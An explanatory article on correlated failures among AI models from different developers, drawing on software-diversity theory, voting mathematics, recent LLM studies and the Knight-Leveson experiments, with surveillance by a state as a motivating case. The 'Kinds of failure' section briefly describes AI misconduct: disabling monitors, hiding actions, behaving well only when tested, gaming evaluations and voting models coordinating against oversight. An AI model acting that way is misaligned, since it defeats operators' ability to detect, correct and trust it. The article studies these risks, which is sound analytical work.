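# Whether Independently Developed Foundation Models Fail Independently

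## What it means for two AI systems to fail independently

Two systems fail independently when a failure by one on some input makes the other neither more nor less likely to fail on that input. Engineers care about this property because the value of a backup largely depends on it. Organisations that depend on a language model face the question of whether another company's model will be right when theirs is wrong. Many researchers who combine several models assume that it often will be, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that there was little large-scale evidence for this assumption.

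### Foundation models and model families

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which its developer or a customer then adapts to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021) introduced the name and warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a foundation model. They collect and filter vast amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its weights) when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model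 with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on selected examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Customers use a system that combines one or more models with filters, a chat window, web access and other software.

A model family, such as Qwen, DeepSeek or GPT, consists of the models that one developer builds from a common line of training, including models of different sizes. Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", blurs the boundaries between families because the student can imitate the answers of another company's model. Families with no such link may still have been trained on much of the same material. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the large overlap in training data and the small number of developers who can afford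 to build leading models as reasons to expect shared failures.

### Faults, failures and coincidence

Reliability engineers distinguish failures from faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault as the underlying cause. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. In a conventional program, the fault might be one wrong line of code. In a language model, it might be a gap in the training data or a behavior learned in post-training, spread across billions of weights, and researchers usually have to infer it from the failures.

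Whether something counts as a failure depends on what the system is for. Avižienis and colleagues say a system can fail by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not adequately describe the job. Adding a second model does not help in the latter case if it works from the same inadequate specification.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that software failure can be described with probabilities because it is uncertain which inputs will arrive, even though a conventional program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. A 1% failure rate means that 1% of inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, produce a wrong result. The same model can therefore have a low failure rate in a tax office and a high one in a police station. Language models add some randomness of their own, because they can answer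 an identical question differently on different occasions.

A coincident failure occurs when two or more systems fail on the same input. If systems A and B fail independently, the rate of coincident failure is the product of their separate rates:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a count that can be checked against test results. If one program fails F₁ out of T tests and another fails F₂, independence predicts F₁ × F₂ / T shared failures on average. Two models that each miss 50 questions out of 1,000 should therefore miss about 2.5 of the same ones. If they shared 25, that would be ten times what independence predicts. A second model would still be useful, because each model would correctly answer half of the questions the other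 gets wrong.

### Three systems and a vote

Suppose an office uses three models, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and accepts whatever verdict at least two of them return. If the models fail independently, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.000297, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, or 0.000001. The vote therefore fails on about 0.03% of inputs, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for one model. If the three models always fail together, the vote fails on 1% of inputs, the same rate as one model.

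Real systems mostly fall somewhere between. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical treatment of teams of AI agents, includes a formula for one simple version of the middle ground. Suppose that on some share ρ of inputs the models behave as if they were a single model, and that on the rest they are independent. The failure rate of the vote is then ρ times the single model's rate, plus (1 − ρ) times the rate for an independent vote. With a 1% failure rate for each model, the formula gives these results:

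| Share of inputs on which the models act as one | Vote of three fails on | Vote of five fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

When the models share a tenth of their failures, a majority vote of three fails about four times as often as it would if they failed independently. Adding two more models then helps very little, because no number of extra voters can push the failure rate below 0.1%. That floor is specific to this simple pattern of sharing, and other patterns with the same average correlation have different floors.

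The formula also treats all wrong answers as the same, which is pessimistic for open-ended questions. If three models out of five are wrong but give three different answers, the correct answer can still win with two votes. On a yes-or-no question, the three wrong models must give the same answer, so they win the vote. It therefore matters both how often models fail on the same inputs and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

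The vote can be even more reliable than it would be if the models failed independently. If each of the three models failed on a separate 1% of inputs, no two would ever be wrong at once, and the vote would never fail.

### Switching, standby and voting

An organisation can use a second model family in several ways, and they make quite different demands on it.

Switching means replacing one model with another, perhaps because the vendor has withdrawn the old one or users have found a serious defect in it. The replacement has to lack that defect and do the rest of the job well enough. Other faults the two models share matter less at the time of the switch, but afterwards the organisation again depends on a single model, with any undiscovered faults it has.

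Standby means keeping a second model in reserve. Littlewood and colleagues describe the classic software form, the recovery block, in which one program runs, a check examines its result, and the system goes back and tries a different program if the result fails the check. With a perfect check, two independent models that each fail on 1% of inputs would both fail on only 0.01%, a lower failure rate than the vote of three. But perfect checks are rare. A plausible false answer is harder to notice than a dead connection, so the standby model can go unused when it could have corrected the error.

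Voting means running several models on every input and taking the majority answer. It comes from N-version programming, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes as running several separately produced programs in parallel so that a vote masks the faults of any one. Voting works without anyone knowing which model is wrong, but most of the models have to be right on the same input. It also requires at least three models, because comparing two can only show that they disagree.

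Sometimes an operator only needs to know that two systems disagree. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes Airbus flight computers that work in pairs with different software. If a pair's computers disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another takes over. In CANDU nuclear reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so no vote between them is needed. This works because stopping a reactor is safe. A welfare office has no equally safe fallback, since refusing a payment and making a wrong one can both do harm.

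### Kinds of failure

How much a second model helps also depends on what went wrong, and a single figure for how often two models fail together would combine failures with very different causes.

In an outage, the model gives no answer. The cause may be technical, or the provider may have unilaterally denied the customer access, which *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists among the risks of the technology. A second developer looks most useful for this kind of failure, provided that the two do not rely on the same data centre and are not subject to the same government.

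An ordinary mistake is a wrong result on an input that a comparable model might well have handled correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice.

A shared blind spot is a class of inputs on which models from different developers tend to be wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a clear case in multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's low score to correlated errors. The models' uneven quality probably contributed too, since a majority vote counts weak and strong models equally.

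In a politically required refusal, a model declines to answer, or gives a prescribed answer, because the state demands it. Chinese rules require this of models open to the public. The model is working as its developer intended, but the refusal is a failure for anyone who needs the answer for a legitimate task, such as a police analyst who asks for a summary of a banned leaflet. A rule that binds every developer in a country can cause all of their models to fail on the same questions.

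Misconduct is behaviour by an AI system that goes against the instructions or interests of its operators, such as disabling a monitor or hiding what it has done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. This makes misconduct hard to handle with any of the three arrangements. A model that behaves well whenever it is checked will not trigger a switch to a standby, and a vote gives no protection if the voters coordinate.

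### Why the question matters to a regime

A government might use AI to read surveillance reports, rank people for questioning and decide on permits. Human officials with the same training make some of the same mistakes, but one office sometimes catches what another missed. That is less likely if every office uses the same model, a condition researchers call algorithmic monoculture. A model that overlooks one kind of threat or wrongly flags one kind of person will make that error in every district. An outage could halt the work if too few trained staff remain to do it by hand. Misconduct would be worse, because the system would be exercising state powers.

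An official who buys a second model family as a precaution can greatly overestimate its value by multiplying the two models' failure rates. If two models each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.01% of inputs. If half of each model's failures coincide with the other's, both will fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

### Separate development and separate failure

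Contracts and staff lists can establish that two companies developed their AI systems independently. Independent failure concerns how the systems behave, so only their results on the same inputs can show whether they fail independently.

Littlewood and colleagues trace how engineers came to equate independent development with independent failure. Early advocates of N-version programming understood independence mainly to mean that the teams did not communicate. They seem to have assumed that if the teams were kept separate enough, their programs' failures would be statistically independent. But in a 1986 experiment, separately written programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

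Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two organisations can meet the technical, managerial and financial conditions for independence in an established engineering standard for verification and still license the same AI model or train on the same public data. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a pair of systems on a given mix of inputs, so a model may be independent of one partner and closely correlated with another. Ghanem lists what a pair can share: training data, the ancestry of the weights, the training and alignment procedure, the surrounding software, the method of checking results, and the standard that the checks apply. Choosing a different vendor changes the alignment procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but typically leaves much of the training data in common.

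*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) directly tested whether AI agents fail more independently when their models come from different vendors. Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Substituting a different model reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons, but choosing that model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further. The paper acknowledges that one of the substitutes was also less capable, so the design cannot separate the effect of a different approach from that of lower skill. The lack of a significant vendor effect also does not prove that vendors never matter, but it fits the broader judgement in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a set of models is, and that an auditor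 has to measure how the models themselves behave.

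## Probability theory: why separately built systems tend to fail together

Two teams that never communicate can still find the same inputs hard, and this alone makes their programs fail together more often than if their failures were independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, proves this for programs written separately to one specification. The proof uses only basic probability and assumes that the teams really do work independently, which favors the case for having a backup.

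### The difficulty function

The model treats writing a program as a random draw from the many programs a team might write for a given specification, some more likely than others. For each input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that the drawn program fails on x. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs, which a team would write with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. If only the second and third programs fail on some input, that input's difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

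Difficulty therefore depends on both the input and how people build programs. For language models, the closest equivalent is the probability that a model drawn from all those that developers might have trained gets a particular question wrong.

Suppose two teams independently develop one version each, and both versions are given the same input x. Each version fails with probability θ(x), and their failures on x are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Someone who knows the input and its difficulty learns nothing about the second version from seeing the first one fail.

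But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive. The overall failure rates are averages across all inputs, weighted by use. Writing E for such an average, one version fails at the rate E[θ] and both versions fail at the rate E[θ²]. The average of a set of squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread. Therefore:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

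The first term, (E[θ])², is the rate independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard. If some are harder than others, independently developed versions will on average fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

They used coins to show that the effect is not mysterious. Suppose two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails on 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26%, because the same condition affects both coins.

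### A worked example

The effect can be much larger. Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and the remaining 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5.

- One version fails on (0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.5) = 0.00599, or about 0.6% of inputs.
- Both versions fail on (0.99 × 0.001²) + (0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.0025, or about 0.25% of inputs.
- Independence predicts 0.00599² = 0.000036, or about 0.0036% of inputs.

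The two versions fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Each version fails on only 0.6% of inputs overall, but once one has failed, the other fails about 42% of the time (0.0025 divided by 0.00599). This is because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard. It raises the chance of a hard input from 1% to about 83%, and the second version fails on half of hard inputs.

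A low rate of shared failure therefore doesn't show that versions fail independently, because dependence comes from how much difficulty varies across inputs. Backups can still help when failures are dependent. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of all possible programs to fail. A majority vote of five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicted a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

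Making systems more reliable can also make their failures more correlated. If developers in the worked example eliminated every failure on the easy inputs, each version would fail on 0.5% of inputs instead of 0.6%. Both would still fail together on 0.25%, so the chance that the second fails when the first does would rise from 42% to 50%. If the developers instead fixed failures on the hard inputs, the correlation would fall. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, found opposite trends in the data from two programming experiments and concluded that it is very difficult to predict which trend will hold. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models debugging as a trade-off in which each version becomes more reliable but the versions may become less diverse. For instance, if two teams debug against the same tests, the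 faults that remain in both programs are the ones those tests miss.

Difficulty can also vary for reasons that have little to do with human error. Bishop describes programs that give a positive result if any of several conditions holds. A program that wrongly computes one condition as false still gives the right result whenever another condition is true, so the fault shows only when all the others are false. If the others are all false on a tenth of inputs, two versions with unrelated internal errors will fail together about ten times as often as independence predicts. A screening system that flags a person who meets any of several criteria has this structure, whichever models compute the criteria.

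### Building the systems by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model has one difficulty function because it assumes that every team draws from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Method A now has a difficulty function θA and method B has θB. On any one input, a version from each method fail together with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Across all inputs:

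P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. If it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. This is the theoretical case for forced diversity, where an organisation deliberately has its systems built by different methods.

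Suppose each method again has a hard region containing 1% of inputs, but the two regions do not overlap. Each method has θ = 0.5 in its own hard region and θ = 0.001 everywhere else, so each version still fails on about 0.6% of inputs. In either hard region, the chance that both versions fail is 0.5 × 0.001, and elsewhere it is 0.001². The total is (0.02 × 0.0005) + (0.98 × 0.000001) = 0.000011, or about 0.0011% of inputs. That is less than a third of the 0.0036% expected if failures were independent, and less than a two-hundredth of the rate for two versions with the same hard region.

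The advantage disappears quickly if the regions overlap. In this example, joint failures reach the independent rate once 1% of each hard region lies inside the other. If half of each region lies inside the other, both versions fail on about 0.13% of inputs, 35 times the independent rate. An organisation that expects two model families to fail independently is therefore assuming that almost no input that is hard for one is hard for the other.

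Covariance can be negative. Bishop reports pairs of faults in a nuclear protection program where one version's wrong output was always 1 and the other's was always 0, so one of the two was always right. Similarly, a model that errs only by approving bad applications never errs on the same application as one that errs only by rejecting good ones. Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they thought a positive one likely. They still expected using different methods to help, because two equally good methods usually differ somewhat in which cases are hard for them.

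The condition "equally good" matters because a second method that is worse overall may fail on A's hard inputs more often than A does, even if it fails on them less often than on its own hard inputs. An organisation may then do better with two versions from the stronger method than with one from each.

Littlewood and colleagues note that greater diversity can make a majority vote of three worse. If every version built by one method fails on the same 1% of inputs, a vote of three such versions also fails on 1%. Suppose instead that the versions come from three methods, A, B and C. Each version still fails on 1% of inputs, but A and B fail together on one set of 0.5%, A and C on another, and B and C on a third. Two of the three versions are then wrong on 1.5% of inputs, and the vote fails on all of them. A system that needed only one of the three to be correct, such as a set of three separate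 shutdown systems, would never fail. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to spread methods across versions for certain systems that need only one correct version, but no comparably simple rule for votes of three.

### Why extra voters stop helping

The difficulty function also explains why adding versions to a vote can stop improving it. If θ is below 0.5 on an input, most possible versions get it right, and a large enough vote almost certainly will too. If θ is above 0.5, most versions get it wrong, and adding more makes a wrong result more likely. At exactly 0.5, the vote has an even chance of failing, however many versions take part. The table gives the chance that a majority vote fails on a single input, assuming every wrong version returns the same wrong answer.

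| Difficulty of the input | One version | Vote of three | Vote of five | Vote of nine | Limit for a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 100% |

As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of inputs with θ above 0.5, plus half the share with θ of exactly 0.5. In the worked example this floor is 0.5%, compared with a failure rate of 0.6% for a single version. A vote of three is already within 0.001 percentage points of the floor, so adding more versions barely helps. If the versions failed independently, the vote of three would have a failure rate of about 0.01%.

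Eckhardt and Lee showed that there can be an optimal number of versions, beyond which adding more raises the failure rate. They also constructed cases in which a vote is worse than a single version. On average, a vote cannot be worse than a single version if no input has a difficulty above 0.5, but an operator who does not know which inputs most models fail on cannot be sure that this condition holds.

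Work on language models has reached the same kind of floor by a slightly different route. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gave each model a hidden score on every case, part of which all the models share. If a single model is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, the error rate of an unlimited majority vote is:

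Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The formula amounts to Eckhardt and Lee's model with a particular shape for the difficulty function. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derived the same floor and showed that, in its symmetric setting, a majority vote is the best way to combine the models' answers, so no other voting rule would remove the floor there.

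Li and Hai then estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of about 14% for a vote among an unlimited number of them, compared with 20% for one model. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote of three runs barely reduced losses.

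Operators can still choose which errors to risk. If approving a bad case is worse than rejecting a good one, they can require more than a simple majority for approval. In Li and Hai's tests, about four-fifths of the improvement over majority voting came from setting the threshold according to how bad each error is, and the rest came from taking the correlations into account.

A system that selects one model's answer by some means other than majority vote faces a looser limit. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that no vote or automatic selector can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In the worked example, three versions are all wrong on about 0.125% of inputs, and ten versions on about 0.001%. A selector that always recognised the right answer would therefore keep improving with extra versions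 long after the vote's error rate had levelled off at 0.5%. In the Colombian legal test, at least one model was right on far more questions than the majority was.

Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, which puts β at 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 8%. Some of these shared failures may come from the automatic grading, because a faulty answer key or an unusual answer format would count against every model. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when the questions were multiple-choice, but every model failed on ten of the questions when Chen removed the options.

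To find β, an organisation with three or more models has to count how often they all fail together, because the rates at which pairs fail together do not determine it. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In Chen's mathematics data, estimates of β from pairwise correlations were 2.1% to 2.6%, about half the observed figure or less.

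### Why testing cannot confirm independence for very rare failures

Butler and Finelli (1991) argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for extremely reliable systems, no practical amount of testing can show that a particular set of versions fails independently.

If separately built versions fail independently, engineers can measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and use those rates to calculate the system's. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million executions, and a voter compares their results every second. With independence, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions, so the system has roughly a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the same failure rates are consistent with a chance anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

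The rate of coincident failure enters the formula for system failure directly, with no other small number multiplying it to make an error in it harmless. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers must therefore show that coincident failures are at least that rare, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system would. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a test with ten copies running at once would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure.

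A long test without a coincident failure can be misleading. In one of their scenarios, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts that a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. They actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. After 100 years of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no coincident failure and might conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can refute independence when shared failures are common enough to observe, but they cannot establish it for systems that fail this rarely.

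Most uses of language models involve far higher failure rates, which makes testing more practical. If two models are each wrong on 1% of inputs, figures from Littlewood and colleagues imply that about 46,000 tests without a joint failure would give 99% confidence that they fail together no more often than independence predicts. Running that many tests is feasible for questions with an answer key but expensive when an expert has to judge each case. Butler and Finelli's objection seems to apply in full to rare and very harmful failures, including some forms of AI misconduct.

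### What the theory assumes and leaves open

Both models of coincident failure assume that developers work independently, so that on any given input, one version's failure does not change the probability that another fails. AI companies probably do not meet this condition, because their training data overlap and some distil one another's models. Such links can raise the rate of shared failures above E[θ²]. In the worked example, two independently developed versions fail together on 0.25% of inputs, whereas a version and its exact copy would fail together on 0.6%, the version's own failure rate. A model and one distilled from it would presumably fall in between. *Extension to models of coincident failure in multiversion software* (Salako, 2012) extends the theory to developments that influence one another.

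The results are also averages over all the pairs of versions that teams might have produced. Eckhardt and Lee stressed that two particular versions can have faults that never coincide, even though the average pair fails together more often than it would if failures were independent. The theory gives a strong reason to expect shared failures between, say, a Qwen model and a GPT model, but it cannot predict how many.

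Calculating that number from the theory requires θ(x), and estimating θ(x) takes many independently developed versions of the same system. Ordinary projects have one or two. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) used more than 2.5 million entries to an online programming contest, which supplied enough programs for each problem to measure the difficulty of each input. Researchers can attempt something similar with the hundreds of language models now available, for instance by using item response models, which infer the difficulty of test questions from many test-takers' answers. Such estimates describe the models that developers have built, which are not a random sample of those they might have built.

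Finally, the calculations assume that inputs arrive independently from a stable mix. Suppose the share of hard inputs in the worked example rises from 1% to 5%, perhaps because people under surveillance adopt slang that few models understand. Both versions then fail together on 1.25% of inputs, up from 0.25%. But an auditor who tracked only the ratio of joint failures to the rate expected under independence would think the backup had improved, because that ratio falls from about 70 to about 19 as each version fails much more often.

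## Experiments with human programmers

To measure how often independently written programs fail together, researchers need many programs written for the same task and a reliable way to tell when each one is wrong. They have collected such programs from students, professional teams and entrants to an online contest.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave one specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to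 remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions by email, so that nobody would pick up hints in conversation.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the faults they shared. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure. By their estimate, a million such radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real operation.

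The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. To test whether this could be chance, Knight and Leveson assumed that each program fails at its own observed rate, independently of the others, and calculated the probability P that at least two fail on a given input. With n inputs and K observed coincident failures, the test statistic is:

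z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The test statistic is the gap, in standard deviations, between the observed number of joint failures and the number expected under independence. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51. If failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 tests, a tenth of the number observed. The excess is far greater for larger groups of programs. Under independence, three or more programs would most likely never have failed together in the million tests. They did so on 704 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

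Programs from different universities still failed together far more often than independence predicts. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although independence predicts less than one shared failure. Across all pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program, there were 1,773 shared failures, against about 59 expected. These failures were spread very unevenly across the pairs. In 90 pairs, both programs failed at least once during the tests, but 54 of those pairs never failed on the same input, so an engineer who had commissioned one of the 54 would have seen no sign of a problem.

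### The same mistakes in the same places

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. The two unshared faults they describe were ordinary slips. In one, the programmer typed the wrong index in a function call, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were generally more obscure. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer left out one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed because of it, the first did too.

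Programs with the same fault sometimes failed on different inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. The mistake made each program fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but only eight of those inputs made more than one program fail.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the programs' failures to the faults that caused them. Different programmers had sometimes made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases create difficulty in several parts of the solution. The difficulty function can therefore be high for an input even when no two programmers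 make the same mistake on it. Consistent with this, the students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble.

Testing may also increase the proportion of remaining faults that are shared. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. Bishop reports figures from an experiment with reactor-protection software that are consistent with this. The specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found in the three versions, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

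### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had co-written an early proposal for N-version programming. He and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of the technique, arguing that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered these criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

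The critics said their own experiments had come out differently. Six UCLA teams, each working in a different programming language, had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, so the relevant test is whether failures coincide, and that UCLA had published no such test. This seems right, because the analysis by Brilliant and colleagues shows that different faults can cause programs to fail together, and the cosine mistake shows that programs with the same fault need not.

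The critics also thought the programs were poor, because Knight and Leveson had imposed no common development method and had used only 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit to enter the experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson allowed that the UCLA test cases may have been chosen for their difficulty. They doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults, and cited Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

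Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the versions failed, even though no wrong answer wins a majority if those versions give different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer when one is needed has also failed. Which view is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. Voting on the programs' outputs one element at a time, as the critics had suggested, gave identical results.

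Avižienis and Lyu pointed out that the missile specification ran to six pages and that one student had met it in 327 lines of code. UCLA's specification had 64 pages, and its programs had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson considered the programs in both experiments tiny, since even a medium-sized industrial program has 50,000 lines or more. They added that UCLA's document was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ. The UCLA researchers had also called part of it overspecified. Designers of voting systems face a conflict here, because programs that produce comparable intermediate values are easier to vote on but also more alike.

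The critics claimed that UCLA had stricter rules for keeping its programmers apart. Knight and Leveson said that the rules were the same and that some of their own programmers had been 3,000 miles apart.

UCLA paid two-person teams to work full-time for 12 weeks in the summer, while the missile programmers each worked alone on a class project. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why pay or the time of year would make programmers less likely to make the same mistakes. They accepted that professionals might produce different results, but not necessarily fewer coincident failures, since students' errors could well be more random. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

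The reply refutes the claim that UCLA had demonstrated independence. It gives less support to the idea that the missile result holds for other software, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that it might not. The task may have been unusually prone to shared failure. Bishop notes that its specification joins many conditions with "or", which can hide unrelated errors and then expose them on the same inputs. By his analysis, this structure alone could raise joint failures to ten to a hundred times the independent rate, enough to account for the tenfold excess. Only an experiment on a different kind of program could settle whether the result holds more widely.

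### The NASA experiment

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported on 20 versions of an aerospace program that 60 programmers from four universities had developed and certified. Its authors included Knight and one of his critics, Kelly. The program takes readings from several motion sensors, identifies the faulty ones and calculates acceleration from the rest. The versions did not fail independently, even though, according to Bishop, this kind of arithmetic leaves very little room for an "or" to mask errors.

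Bishop attributes much of the shared failure to near-identical faults, which arose when programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem itself. Two quite different faults in the part of the program that identifies bad sensors also led to many joint failures, because both tended to produce wrong results just when a sensor's status changed.

Published summaries disagree on how much voting helped. Bishop says that voting among three versions reduced the failure rate by an average factor of only four, while the rates that Knight and Leveson list in their reply imply a factor of about 30. The benefit varied greatly between operating conditions, which the summaries may weight differently. It also depended on which three versions were voting. In Bishop's account, between 60% and 80% of the possible trios masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, but a tenth of them reduced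 the failure rate by 20% or less. The average benefit may therefore be a poor predictor of what an organisation gets from the three systems it buys.

The critics' rules for managing separate teams, which require a coordinator to send every correction to the specification to all teams and check that they have acted on it, seem to have helped in later experiments. Bishop reports that in a flight-control experiment that followed a revised version of the rules, no faults due to the specification remained after acceptance testing. On average, three versions voting together failed about 13 times less often than a single version. Experience probably matters too. When skilled teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a small reactor-protection program under good quality control, comparing the three programs revealed no design mistakes. Every fault came from omissions and ambiguities in the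 specification, and two of the faults appeared in two programs. Better programmers and stricter management can reduce the number of shared faults, but neither experiment showed that the remaining failures were independent.

### Thousands of entries to an online contest

Experiments with 20 or 27 programs for a single task cannot show how far a result generalises. Van der Meulen had programs that entrants to the online contest had submitted for about 1,500 problems, and he analysed more than 60 of those problems. For each, he took every author's first attempt, discarded programs that never gave a right answer, and ran the rest on a set of inputs, usually 2,500 or 10,000. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) draws on 36,123 programs for a single problem.

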